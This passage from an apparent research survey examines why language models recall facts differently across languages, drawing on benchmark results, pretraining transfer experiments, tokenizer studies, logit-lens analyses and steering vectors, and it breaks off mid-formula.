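The open-weight models were Aya-Expanse (8B and 32B), four versions of the 3B model Tiny Aya, LLaMA-3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen3 (8B, 14B and 32B), Qwen3.5 27B, Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B), Gemma 4 31B, Mistral 7B and the Swiss model Apertus (8B and 70B). The table shows the accuracy of some of them on region-specific questions, with two closed models for comparison.

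| Model | Original language | English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (closed) | 78.9% | 69.2% | +9.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (closed) | 67.9% | 63.6% | +4.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.9% | 61.1% | +3.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.2% | 55.6% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 54.3% | 54.5% | −0.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B | 53.6% | 56.2% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 53.6% | 56.6% | −3.0 |
| Aya-Expanse 32B | 47.4% | 52.1% | −4.7 |
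| Aya-Expanse 8B | 38.3% | 47.2% | −8.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 32.9% | 43.9% | −11.0 |

All four closed models did better in the original language, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. Eighteen of the twenty open-weight models did better in English, by up to 11.0 points. The exceptions were the two larger Gemma models in the table. The twenty include Apertus 70B twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

The results behind these averages vary widely by language. Romanou and colleagues also tested each combination of model and language separately. Of 1,800 combinations with open-weight models, 674 showed a significant advantage for English and 181 for the original language. Chance alone would produce about 45 in each direction, so some open-weight models do answer better in certain local languages. LLaMA-3.1 70B, for example, did significantly better in the original language for 9 languages and in English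 for 29.

The effect can vary within one language. Averaged over the models, asking in Chinese instead of English raised scores by 3.6 points on questions from mainland China but lowered them by 1.2 points on questions from Hong Kong.

### Missing knowledge or weak language ability

A model may fail a Twi question about Ghana because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because its Twi is too weak. The region-agnostic questions help separate these explanations because they require the same language ability but no local knowledge. The next table shows accuracy in the original language minus accuracy in English for three of the question types.

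| Model | Region-agnostic | Region-anchored | Region-embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.2 | +2.1 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −4.8 | −6.4 | +1.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B | −10.1 | −7.6 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | −7.3 | −9.9 | −2.0 |
| Aya-Expanse 32B | −13.0 | −12.8 | −3.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | −16.3 | −19.2 | −5.9 |

LLaMA-3.1 70B lost 10 points on general questions when it had to answer in the original language, but almost nothing on questions about knowledge from local sources. A disadvantage on general questions seems to be normal, since *The Masked Advantage* (2026) found that on questions unrelated to culture, no model did better in the local language than in English in any of 13 languages, including French and Chinese. Compared with that baseline, the local language seems to help LLaMA-3.1 70B with local subjects, but not enough to make it more accurate than it is in English.

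Scoring explains part of the pattern, because a model that already scores close to chance (25%) cannot fall much further. LLaMA-3.1 8B kept 43% of its above-chance score when it switched from English to the original language, on both region-agnostic and region-embedded questions, so it shows no local benefit. LLaMA-3.1 70B kept 76% on region-agnostic questions and 99% on region-embedded ones.

Translation may also explain part of the local language's apparent advantage. People did not check every translation by GPT-5.5, and a local term can lose its meaning in English. Language and linguistics is the largest subject area, with 28,000 questions, and a question about Turkish spelling, for example, may make little sense in translation.

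Romanou and colleagues use a different calculation. They take the questions that a model answered correctly in English and work out what share it got wrong in the original language. They do this separately for region-specific and region-agnostic questions, then subtract:

extra regional loss = loss on region-specific questions − loss on region-agnostic questions

The result is largest for Qwen3 32B, at 5.8 points (32.7% − 26.9%), and slightly below zero for LLaMA-3.1 70B. Most of the loss therefore comes from general difficulty with the language, not from a special problem with local facts.

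Lucky guesses could explain even the 5.8-point difference. Region-specific questions are harder, so a larger share of the correct English answers to them are guesses. A model that guesses again in another language will usually be wrong. If guesses in the two languages are independent, guessing alone would produce a difference of about 7 points for Qwen3 32B.

Some facts appear to be missing from the models altogether, so switching languages is unlikely to help with them. On 13.6% of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions, the models as a group did no better than chance in either language. The share was 34% for Ghana and 30% for Nigeria.

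*NaijaFacts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Nigeria. Models received questions in Nigerian Pidgin, Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, and answered either in the same language or in English. The answer language changed accuracy by at most two points, and the study attributes this small difference to missing knowledge.

But the questions stayed in the Nigerian languages, so a model that misunderstood one would fail either way. Misunderstanding seems common. When questions about Britain and the United States were in Nigerian languages instead of English, Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost 28 to 32 points, about two thirds of their correct answers. Misunderstanding could also explain some of their failures on Nigerian facts.

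### Local questions in 31 languages

Multiple-choice questions let a model select a correct answer that it could not produce. In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) required models to write a short answer instead. They started from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each of 31 languages and had annotators remove topics that are well known worldwide. Native speakers then wrote 500 questions per language, and human translators translated the non-English questions into English.

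The table shows results for open-weight models on half of the questions. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer. The last column is accuracy in the local language minus accuracy on the same questions in English, with a margin of error of about one to three points.

| Model | Average accuracy | Local language minus English |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 405B, base | 34.3% | +6.4 |
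| LLaMA-3.1 405B, chat | 27.7% | +4.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B, base | 26.9% | +2.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B, chat | 21.7% | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 19.7% | +2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, chat | 2.5% | −1.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 21.6% | −2.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, chat | 10.1% | −5.4 |

The base versions of LLaMA and Qwen, which are trained only to continue text, did better in the local language, and the largest LLaMA model had the biggest advantage. The results for the chat versions, which are trained further to follow instructions, are less reliable because these models often didn't use the required answer format, especially in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, appeared to gain 24 points from the local language only because of these formatting errors.

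LLaMA-3.1 70B did slightly better in the local language here but worse on the exam questions. The choice of languages may explain this, since a local language can only help if the model is reasonably good at it. The exam collection includes 32 African languages, many of which LLaMA probably handles badly. MultiLoKo has a similar pattern on a smaller scale, where the Bengali questions ranked 26th among the languages when asked in Bengali but 4th when asked in English.

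Models also recall different facts in each language. Of the questions that LLaMA-3.1 405B answered correctly in at least one of the two languages, it answered 46% correctly in both. For the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, the share was 40%. A model's average accuracy can therefore be nearly the same in both languages even when it gets many facts right in only one.

### Korean questions in Korean and English

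Neither of these two benchmarks measures abstention separately. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) measured it in *KoSimpleQA* with 938 short questions about Korean culture, from history to television shows. They machine-translated the questions into English, and people checked the translations. HCX SEED and Kanana are Korean models.

| Model | Correct, Korean | Correct, English | Not attempted, Korean | Not attempted, English |
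|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCX SEED 14B | 31.6% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 44.9% |
| Kanana 1.5 8B | 27.7% | 10.6% | 1.2% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28.3% | 27.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B | 15.6% | 27.2% | 0.2% | 40.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.5% | 14.5% | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The models answered questions about the same Korean subjects in Korean and English. HCX SEED and Kanana did much better in Korean, LLaMA-3.1 70B and Qwen3 did better in English, and Gemma 3 did about equally well in both. So models aren't always more accurate about local subjects in the local language. Their training seems to matter more, and the Korean developers of HCX SEED and Kanana probably used a larger share of Korean text.

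The change in abstention was even larger. LLaMA-3.1 70B attempted almost every question in Korean and got 84% of all questions wrong. In English, it declined to answer about 40% and got only 32% wrong. Its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 15.7% in Korean to 46.0% in English. HCX SEED also abstained much more often in English, but its accuracy on attempted questions fell from 33.6% to 15.4%. More frequent abstention is not always a sign that a model is skipping the questions it would get wrong.

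Letting a model reason before it answered helped mostly in its weaker language. HCX SEED gained 6.8 points in English and 2.4 in Korean, and its abstention rate in English dropped from 44.9% to 0.6%. Qwen3 32B gained 2.0 points in Korean and 0.4 in English.

### From short answers to long texts

If these results carry over to biographies, models would be less accurate about local figures than about the famous people in existing tests, both in English and in the local language. The gap between languages might be smaller for local figures, since the original language was at less of a disadvantage on region-embedded exam questions. Aya-Expanse and the smaller LLaMA model would probably still be more accurate in English.

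A biography in the local language and one in English may also have the same factual precision but contain different correct facts. Factual precision does not measure this difference because it counts correct facts without comparing them across texts.

But Braslavski and colleagues point out that it is unclear how closely accuracy in short answers is related to accuracy in long texts. A model could, for example, write a vague but accurate biography of a local politician whose birthplace and party it does not know. The abstention rates in the Korean test do not predict whether a model will leave doubtful claims out of a long text. A model that answers "I don't know" to a question about a Korean singer might still invent a career for her when asked for her biography.

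## Why do facts learned in one language often fail to carry over to another during pretraining?

Languages in different scripts share few tokens, and experiments show that this alone can stop a model from using a fact in one language after training on it in another. Facts about famous names carry over from English more often, but models still recall a fact best in a language in which it appeared many times in their training data. The experiments tested short answers, multiple-choice questions or how well a model predicts text, but not long-form text. Most of the evidence comes from small models that researchers trained for the purpose.

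### How a model acquires a fact

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model reads text and predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely. Each document that mentions that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw strengthens the link between her and the city a little. After many such documents, the model can answer a question about her birthplace that it has never seen, but a single mention usually has too little effect for this.

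Training on an English document directly raises the probability of the English word "Warsaw". It raises the probability of the Arabic word for Warsaw only if the model has connected the two languages internally, so that a change for one also affects the other.

### Frequency and recall in OLMo-7B

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, followed this process in OLMo-7B, an open-weight model whose mostly English training text is also public. This let them count how often each fact occurred in the text. They tested the model's recall of 1,197 facts in 12 languages: Arabic, Catalan, Chinese, English, French, Greek, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Ukrainian. They used checkpoints saved every 1,000 training steps up to step 50,000, then every 5,000 up to step 400,000, by which point the model had been trained on about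 1.7 trillion tokens.

A fact's frequency here is the number of documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as France and Paris. At step 400,000, the logarithm of this frequency correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer across all languages. The correlation was weak at step 10,000 but already strong at step 30,000. English accuracy reached about 80% by step 50,000 and hardly rose after that.

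Frequency is a less reliable predictor of whether the model recalls a single fact. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the frequency threshold that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it did not. The table shows results for seven of the languages.

| Language | Best threshold (documents) | Facts classified correctly | Facts recalled despite being below the threshold |
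|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| French | 19 | 64% | 134 |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 63% | 384 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
| Korean | 402 | 80% | 238 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |

The high figure for Arabic is less impressive than it looks. The threshold misclassified about 200 Arabic facts, and in nearly all of these cases it predicted failure but the model recalled the fact. If the model knew few facts in Arabic, predicting failure for every fact would have worked almost as well.

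The last column contains the facts that may have carried over from English, where they usually appeared much more often. Most involved named entities and had few possible answers, such as a place's continent or a person's religion. Languages written in the Latin script benefited for more types of fact, including citizenship, probably because many names look similar. Bulgaria, for example, is "Bulgària" in Catalan and "Bulgaristan" in Turkish. For the facts in the last column, the model's internal representations of the questions were also closer to those of the English versions than they were for the rare facts it got wrong.

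This doesn't prove that the knowledge came from English, because a model can often guess a continent from the sound of a name. "Rare" is also relative, since the Catalan group includes facts that appeared in up to 2,505 documents. Liu and colleagues observed a single model and did not change its training text, so they could not test what caused the correct answers.

### Removing facts from the training text

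In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining a 572-million-parameter English model on Persian web text, after removing different sentences for different versions. They then asked about 500 facts with five possible answers each. The wrong answers were plausible, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace.

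| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian, all facts | Accuracy in Persian, facts known in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% |
| Without sentences that mention both subject and answer | 40.0% | 48.9% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 61.6% |

Removing every mention of the subjects from the Persian text lowered accuracy by 14 points, while removing a similar amount of unrelated text did not lower it, so the model had learned many of these facts from Persian text. But some knowledge did carry over from English. Among the facts the model knew in English, Persian training raised accuracy by 32 points with the complete text and by 12 points when the text never mentioned the subjects and so gave no direct source for the facts.

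When Oji and colleagues replaced the removed sentences with neutral ones that kept the subject's name, overall accuracy in Persian dropped further, to 28.0%, so unfamiliar spelling was not the only obstacle.

Facts carried over more often if their subject was common in English text. Accuracy was about 50% for subjects with 100,000 to 10 million English mentions, but for those with fewer than 1,000 it was close to that of the model without Persian training. This could explain why English is a poor source of knowledge about local subjects. The Persian-related subjects had a median of 284 mentions in the English text, compared with 196,000 for the others. Of the facts that the model knew in English, 25.0% of the Persian-related ones carried over, compared with 41.5% of the others, though the 25.0% represents only six of about 24 facts.

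### Invented facts and a cloned language

Persian and English differ in script, grammar and vocabulary, so the removal experiment cannot show which difference matters. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, separated these causes with invented facts and a copy of English. They trained models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters from scratch, half on one language and half on another. The test worked as follows:

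1. They invented 2,048 facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and generated many differently worded documents about each one in each language.
2. They split the facts into 16 groups. Each group appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in the first language and 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in the second, so that the groups covered every combination.
3. After training, they asked multiple-choice questions about the facts in both languages.
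4. They estimated how much each exposure in either language raised accuracy in language A:

accuracy in A = α + β_A × exposures in A + β_B × exposures in B

The transfer score is 100 × β_B/β_A, averaged over both directions. At 100%, an exposure to a fact in the other language helps the model as much as an exposure in the question's language. At 5%, the model needs 20 exposures in the other language to match one in the question's language.

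To make the copy of English, Gaber and colleagues gave every token a duplicate with a different number. The two "languages" had the same words and grammar and were split into tokens the same way, but they shared no tokens. A model receives tokens only as numbers, so its input didn't show which ones were duplicates of each other.

| Languages and change to training | Model size | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
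| English and Arabic | 360M | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic | 7B | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 360M | 1.9% |
| English and its copy | 360M | −2.6% |
| English and its copy | 7B | −1.5% |
| English and its copy, twins share 20% of their embedding | 360M | 8.6% |
| English and its copy, twins share 50% of their embedding | 360M | 82.7% |
| English and its copy, twins start with identical embeddings | 360M | 78.6% |

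An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a token. Scores slightly below zero are noise, so differences of two or three points mean little.

Giving two identical languages separate tokens was enough to block nearly all transfer between them. The model learned embeddings with a similar overall structure for both copies, but did not align each token with its counterpart in the other copy. When counterparts started with identical embeddings, training moved some of them apart.

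Two common remedies barely helped with English and Arabic. Mixing words from both languages in the same text gave a score of 2.2%, and training the model to represent translations similarly gave 2.5%. Using a dictionary to replace each Arabic word with an English one, while keeping the Arabic word order and grammar, raised the score from 0.9% to 12.6%. The same method raised the score for Russian from 1.9% to 23.3%. The replacement is reversible, so a user could still read and write normal Arabic, but it made the text about 30% longer in tokens.

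The shared tokens had to have the same meaning for facts to carry over. With a shuffled dictionary, the score was only 3.0%. Spelling Arabic words in Latin letters gave −0.3%, so a shared alphabet is not enough if the words are unrelated.

A score of 12.6% is far from 100%, so separate tokens cannot be the only barrier between real languages. Gaber and colleagues suggest that flaws in the dictionary and differences in grammar explain some of the remaining gap. In the 7B model, the dictionary only doubled the score, from 5.9% to 12.5%.

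Invented facts are also a particularly hard test because no earlier text connects the two spellings of "Cultramive". Pretraining text mentions a famous person in many languages, sometimes in translations of the same article. This may be why OLMo-7B seemed to carry over some facts about well-known names even though almost no invented facts carried over here.

### The role of script

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, offer an explanation of why models represent facts separately in different languages. They trained models with about 2 million parameters on facts about births and deaths in two artificial languages that shared tokens for names, cities and years. When tested on facts in the language in which they had not read them, some models learned to answer perfectly, while others reached only about 40% accuracy. Early in training, the successful models had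 begun to represent the same fact similarly in both languages.

The model was more likely to separate the languages when the language of a text helped predict the answer, as when Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often. Adding new facts to even out the cities and years between the languages improved transfer, and adding the same facts in a way that increased the imbalance made it worse. Separation was also more likely when the model could easily recognise the language. When Blum and colleagues wrote one language in capital letters and the other in lower case, less knowledge carried over. A separate script would have the same effect, since a single letter is enough to identify Greek.

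Results from larger models fit this explanation but are correlational. In OLMo-7B, accuracy in Greek levelled off early in training, while accuracy in Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin script, kept improving. Blum and colleagues also examined four open-weight models, including LLaMA-3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. The more tokens a language shared with English, the more consistent a model's factual answers were between that language and English, with an average correlation of 0.69. Languages that share tokens with English are often closely related to it and well represented in training text, so the shared tokens may not be the cause of this consistency.

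### Why low-resource languages need more pieces

Developers usually build a tokenizer's fixed vocabulary from a sample of text by giving frequent character sequences their own tokens. If the sample is mostly English, the tokenizer keeps common English words whole but splits words in other languages into smaller pieces. The usual measure of this splitting is fertility, which *FineWeb2* (2025) defines as the average number of tokens per word.

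LLaMA-3.2 uses 1.24 tokens per word in English and 1.60 to 1.71 in Portuguese, French and Spanish, according to *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026). The ratio can be much higher for Indian languages. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that one tokenizer used 2.05 tokens per word in Hindi and 4.97 in Malayalam, which fell to 1.66 and 2.77 after its developers adapted the vocabulary.

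Some languages also have longer words, which need more tokens even with a good tokenizer. Comparing languages that form words in similar ways reduces the effect of word length. Bashkir and Turkish both build long words from many small parts, but the GPT-2 tokenizer uses 7.80 tokens per word in Bashkir and 3.58 in Turkish. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) attributes the difference to the small amount of Bashkir text.

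However, more text does not always help. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) found that raising the share of Nepali in the tokenizer's training text had no effect on fertility (the average number of tokens per word) because of an earlier step that divides the text into words.

### Do more pieces cause more factual errors?

Splitting words into more tokens increases the computation needed to process a language, and it may also lower accuracy. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared accuracy with fertility, the average number of tokens per word, in African languages for 10 models and five subjects. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 comparisons. In the 12 that remained significant after correcting for multiple testing, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 points. But languages with high fertility also have less training text, which could lower accuracy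 by itself.

von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, avoided this problem by changing only the tokenizer. They trained 39 models with about 1 billion parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, each model on one or two of these languages. All tokenizers had the same vocabulary size, but one divided its vocabulary among 419 languages and another among only these five. With the five-language tokenizer, accuracy on a test of factual recall rose by 7 points on average, the largest gain on any of seven tests.

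This is the best evidence that a tokenizer affects factual recall and not only cost, but the gain has more than one possible source. For the same number of tokens, models with the five-language tokenizer were trained on 20% to 48% more text, depending on the language, which also exposed them to more facts. They predicted text better even when trained on equal amounts of text, but von Rad and colleagues did not report factual recall for that comparison.

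Scoring may also exaggerate the gain. Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities of the possible answers, and *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* finds that splitting text into more tokens lowers these probabilities whether or not the model has learned the fact. In that study, using a separate tokenizer for each language reduced the gap with English but did not close it.

Better tokenizers also made the models rely more on the same neurons (small units inside the model) for facts in both languages. Von Rad and colleagues found the neurons that mattered most for a fact in one language, switched them off and measured the damage in the other. They then divided this by the damage from switching off the second language's own neurons. For English and Arabic, the resulting share rose from 0.10 with the 419-language tokenizer to 0.33 with one built for only these two languages. For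 English and French, it rose from 0.34 to 0.56, but for English and Chinese it hardly changed.

The model could already recall these real facts in both languages, so shared neurons are not evidence that it learned a fact in one language and used it in the other. The choice of tokenizer made almost no difference to how much a second language helped a model predict text. Adding English improved prediction of French, left German roughly unchanged, and made Arabic and Chinese slightly worse with every tokenizer.

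No single tokenizer is best for all languages. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared 54 tokenizers and found that their ranking differed from language to language.

### Do languages compete for space in a model?

A model has a fixed number of parameters, so each added language could leave less room for the others. Researchers call this the "curse of multilinguality". They usually measure it as a rise in loss, the model's error in predicting text.

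Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated the effect from models trained on different numbers of languages, as part of a study with 774 training runs. For K languages, N parameters and D training tokens per language, they model the loss as

L = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

L∞ is the lowest possible loss, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The positive exponent 0.11 means that covering more languages requires a larger model. The negative exponent −0.04 means that each language then needs slightly less text of its own, because it benefits from the others. To cover four times as many languages without a higher loss, a model needs about 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, or 32% less per language.

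*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava et al., 2026) compared models trained on 12 and on 200 languages. Loss was measured in the same 12 languages after training on equal amounts of text in each, so less exposure to a language cannot explain the result. In ordinary models, the loss was 0.080 higher with 200 languages, meaning the model gave each correct token a probability about 8% lower on average. The difference was only 0.014 in models with 32 "experts", separate sub-networks of which only one processes each token. Experts add many parameters but little computation per token, so the smaller difference is strong evidence that limited parameter capacity causes much of the increase in loss.

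An average can hide declines in individual languages. Dag and colleagues estimated that a model expanded from 50 to 200 languages needs 1.92 times as much computation to restore the average loss of the original 50. Even then, 32 of those 50 languages would still be worse off than before.

Not every experiment finds that adding languages hurts performance. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages and saw no significant decline, provided each language had enough text. Because the comparison started at 25 languages, it would miss a decline that occurs between one language and 25. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tested the correction of informal spelling. With the total amount of text fixed, accuracy peaked at two or three languages and had dropped by about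 half at 12. But each language also had less text as more were added, so the drop may not come from limited model capacity.

It is less clear that covering more languages increases factual errors. Loss and factual knowledge can change separately. The English–Arabic model trained by Gaber and colleagues predicted text slightly better than a model trained on only one half of its data, yet almost no invented facts carried over between languages. The 30-language study doesn't settle the question either, because its evidence for a link between official language support and hallucination rates is weak.

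### What changes in larger models

Larger models have more room for many languages and may also carry over more facts between them. When Gaber and colleagues went from 360 million to 7 billion parameters, the transfer score rose from 0.9% to 5.9% for English and Arabic but stayed near zero for English and its copy. One possible reason is that real Arabic text shares some numerals and Latin-script names with English, which the copy does not, and a larger model makes better use of these connections.

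No controlled experiment on fact transfer has used a model the size of LLaMA-3 70B, whose biographies were about as accurate in low-resource languages as in English. A model that large may transfer facts between languages much better than a 7B model. It may also need fewer mentions to learn a fact separately in each language, in which case its accuracy would be little evidence of transfer.

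## When a model knows a fact in English, why does it get it wrong in another language?

Researchers have two main explanations. One is that the model works out the answer in an English-like form and makes a mistake either in finding the English answer or in translating it into the other language. The other is that the model has the same knowledge in both languages but is less sure of it in one of them, so its answers in that language vary around the correct one. Experiments support both explanations, mostly in different models. Neither explains errors about facts that a model never learned or could not transfer between languages during pretraining. Nearly all the evidence comes from short answers, and little of it concerns low-resource languages.

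### A path through English

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token and passes an updated list to the next layer. Normally, the model predicts the next token from only the last layer's output. The logit lens applies this prediction step to an earlier layer's output, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there.

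Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, used the logit lens on LLaMA-3.2 3B, which has 28 layers. They wrote 477 facts, such as countries' currencies and musicians' instruments, as unfinished sentences in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, which gave 2,862 prompts. From the results, they propose that the model recalls a fact in three steps. For a Japanese prompt meaning "The main religion in Thailand is", the steps would be:

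1. In the early layers, the model processes the prompt in Japanese.
2. In the middle layers, it retrieves the fact in an English-like form. The word "religion" tends to appear around layer 16, and "Buddhism" becomes the top prediction around layer 21.
3. In the last layers, it converts "Buddhism" into the Japanese word.

Another experiment by Lu and colleagues supports the second step. For each type of fact, they found the five attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that mattered most for English prompts, then switched them off. This clearly damaged the answers the model had got right in other languages but had little effect on those it had got wrong. The model therefore seems to use the same mechanism as in English when it answers correctly in another language, but not when it answers incorrectly.

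Models may not always go through English to answer in another language. In about a quarter of the correct non-English answers, the English answer was not the top prediction at layer 21. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) found a similar sequence of steps in two older open-weight models, but only one relied mainly on English in its middle layers. That was LLaMA2 7B, whose training text was 90% English. BLOOM 560M, with 31% English text, used a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other languages.

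### Errors in retrieval and errors in conversion

LLaMA-3.2 answered only 21.3% of the non-English prompts correctly. In 21.7% of the failures, the correct English answer was the top prediction at layer 21, so the error came later, when the model converted the answer into the target language. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer was not the top prediction at that layer.

These shares depend on the layer examined. The English answer ranked first in 12% of the failures at layer 20, in 22% to 25% at layers 21 to 25, and in 51% at layer 26. The late jump may come from lenient matching, which counted a token as correct if it was any part of the English answer, even a single letter.

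The 78.3% also includes facts that the model did not know in English. It answered 61.3% of the English test prompts correctly, so it missed about 39 facts in every 100. If it also missed those facts in the other languages, 100 non-English prompts would divide up roughly like this:

| Outcome | Prompts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 21 |
| English answer appeared, but conversion failed | 17 |
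| Model could recall the fact in English, but did not retrieve it here | 23 |
| Model did not know the fact in English either | 39 |

On this estimate, conversion causes about two fifths of the errors on facts that the model knows in English, and retrieval causes the rest.

Wang and colleagues think the model fails mainly when converting the answer into the language of the question. For example, when they asked LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, "Ottawa" appeared in the middle layers, but the final answer was the Chinese word for Toronto. They looked for the causes of inconsistency in cases where the model answered correctly in English, which excludes facts the model doesn't know and makes conversion errors more prominent.

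The models' last layers were losing some correct answers. When these layers were replaced with a simple linear formula for each language, fitted on questions that the model had answered correctly, average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. Most of the errors remained.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations while it processes a prompt, to change its behaviour without retraining. Lu and colleagues built one vector for each kind of failure.

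The translation vector is for conversion errors. When the prompt simply asked LLaMA-3.2 to translate the English answers, it got 56.1% right, so it often had the word that it failed to produce when recalling a fact. To calculate the vector, Lu and colleagues compared the average activations at the last token of the two kinds of prompt:

translation vector = average for translation prompts − average for recall prompts

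They added this vector at layer 21, where the English answer usually appears.

The recall vector is meant to correct retrieval errors. It is the average of the activations at the last token of recall prompts, each preceded by five worked examples. This average was doubled and added at layer 3 when the model processed prompts without examples. Each vector was the same for all languages and types of fact.

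With the translation vector, the share of correct English answers that the model converted correctly rose from 39.56% to 67.74%. These figures weight the five languages equally, although Chinese, where the share started at zero, had only about 45 such cases. If every case is weighted equally instead, the share rises from about 50% to 69%.

The next table shows the effect on the accuracy of the final answers.

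| Language | No vector | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4% | 24.7% | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| Japanese | 6.5% | 19.5% | 31.5% | 33.9% |
| Korean | 10.5% | 24.2% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| French | 46.4% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| Spanish | 36.2% | 41.2% | 54.0% | 52.8% |
| English | 61.3% | 58.9% | 72.2% | 63.7% |

Lu and colleagues report an average gain of 19.04 points with both vectors. The table implies about 21 points for the five non-English languages, so the published average probably comes from a different split of the data. Most of the gain was in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, while French gained only two points. The recall vector produced most of the improvement, and adding the translation vector raised average non-English accuracy by only another two points.

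The success of such general vectors is good evidence that the model had knowledge it was not using. It is weaker evidence about the path through English, because the vectors may also have steered the model toward the right kind of answer. Before steering, the top prediction in the later layers was often meaningless, such as "WHAT", and afterwards it was a plausible answer such as "mammals". The recall vector also raised accuracy in English by 11 points, even though English prompts need no conversion. Putting five worked examples in the prompt worked better than the vectors, so steering is more useful for testing the explanation than for correcting the errors.

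None of the six languages is low-resource, and LLaMA-3.2 3B was the only model tested. The results therefore can't show whether steering would help in Bengali or Swahili, where a model may not have learned the word it needs.

### Conversion into low-resource languages

In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) tested conversion in a much wider range of languages. They had Aya-23 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages, including Swahili, Tamil, Nepali and Marathi. They used the logit lens to check whether the right meaning had appeared in any other language before the final layer, and counted a wrong final answer as a conversion failure if it had.

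Conversion failures caused more than half of the errors in 65% of the language pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for LLaMA-3.1. They were the main obstacle for low-resource target languages. When LLaMA-3.1 translated from Spanish into Marathi, for example, they caused 91% of the errors. Only 31% of the correct intermediate answers in Aya-23 and 48.5% in LLaMA-3.1 were in English, and most of the others were in high-resource languages.

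Understanding the input was a separate problem. Aya-23 found the right meaning for 85% of the Spanish words and 76% of the Hindi words, but only 25% of the Telugu words. So even if Aya-23 knows a fact, it may answer a Telugu question about it incorrectly because it misunderstood the question.

The method probably overstates the role of conversion, because the right meaning could appear at any intermediate layer and in any of dozens of languages, while the final answer had to be correct in one particular language. Translating a word also requires no knowledge of the world, so the study shows that conversion into low-resource languages is difficult but doesn't measure how often it causes factual errors.

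In a small test with four language pairs, LLaMA-3.1 70B found the right meaning about as often as the 8B model but converted it correctly more often. Better conversion could be one reason LLaMA-3 70B's biographies were more precise than the 8B model's in low-resource languages.

### Answers that vary around the same knowledge

In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) study the cross-lingual gap by examining a model's answers rather than its layers. The gap is the drop in accuracy when a question is asked in a different language (the target language) from the one in which the model learned the fact (the source language).

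A model usually picks its answer at random according to the probabilities it gives to the possible answers, so asking again can produce a different one. Piratla and colleagues distinguish two ways these probabilities can change in the target language. In an unbiased error, the most likely answer stays the same but its probability falls, while in a biased error a different answer becomes the most likely.

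In their mathematical model, every possible answer has a score, and z is the list of scores. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

source language: softmax(α_s × z)

target language, unbiased error: softmax(α_t × z), with α_t smaller than α_s

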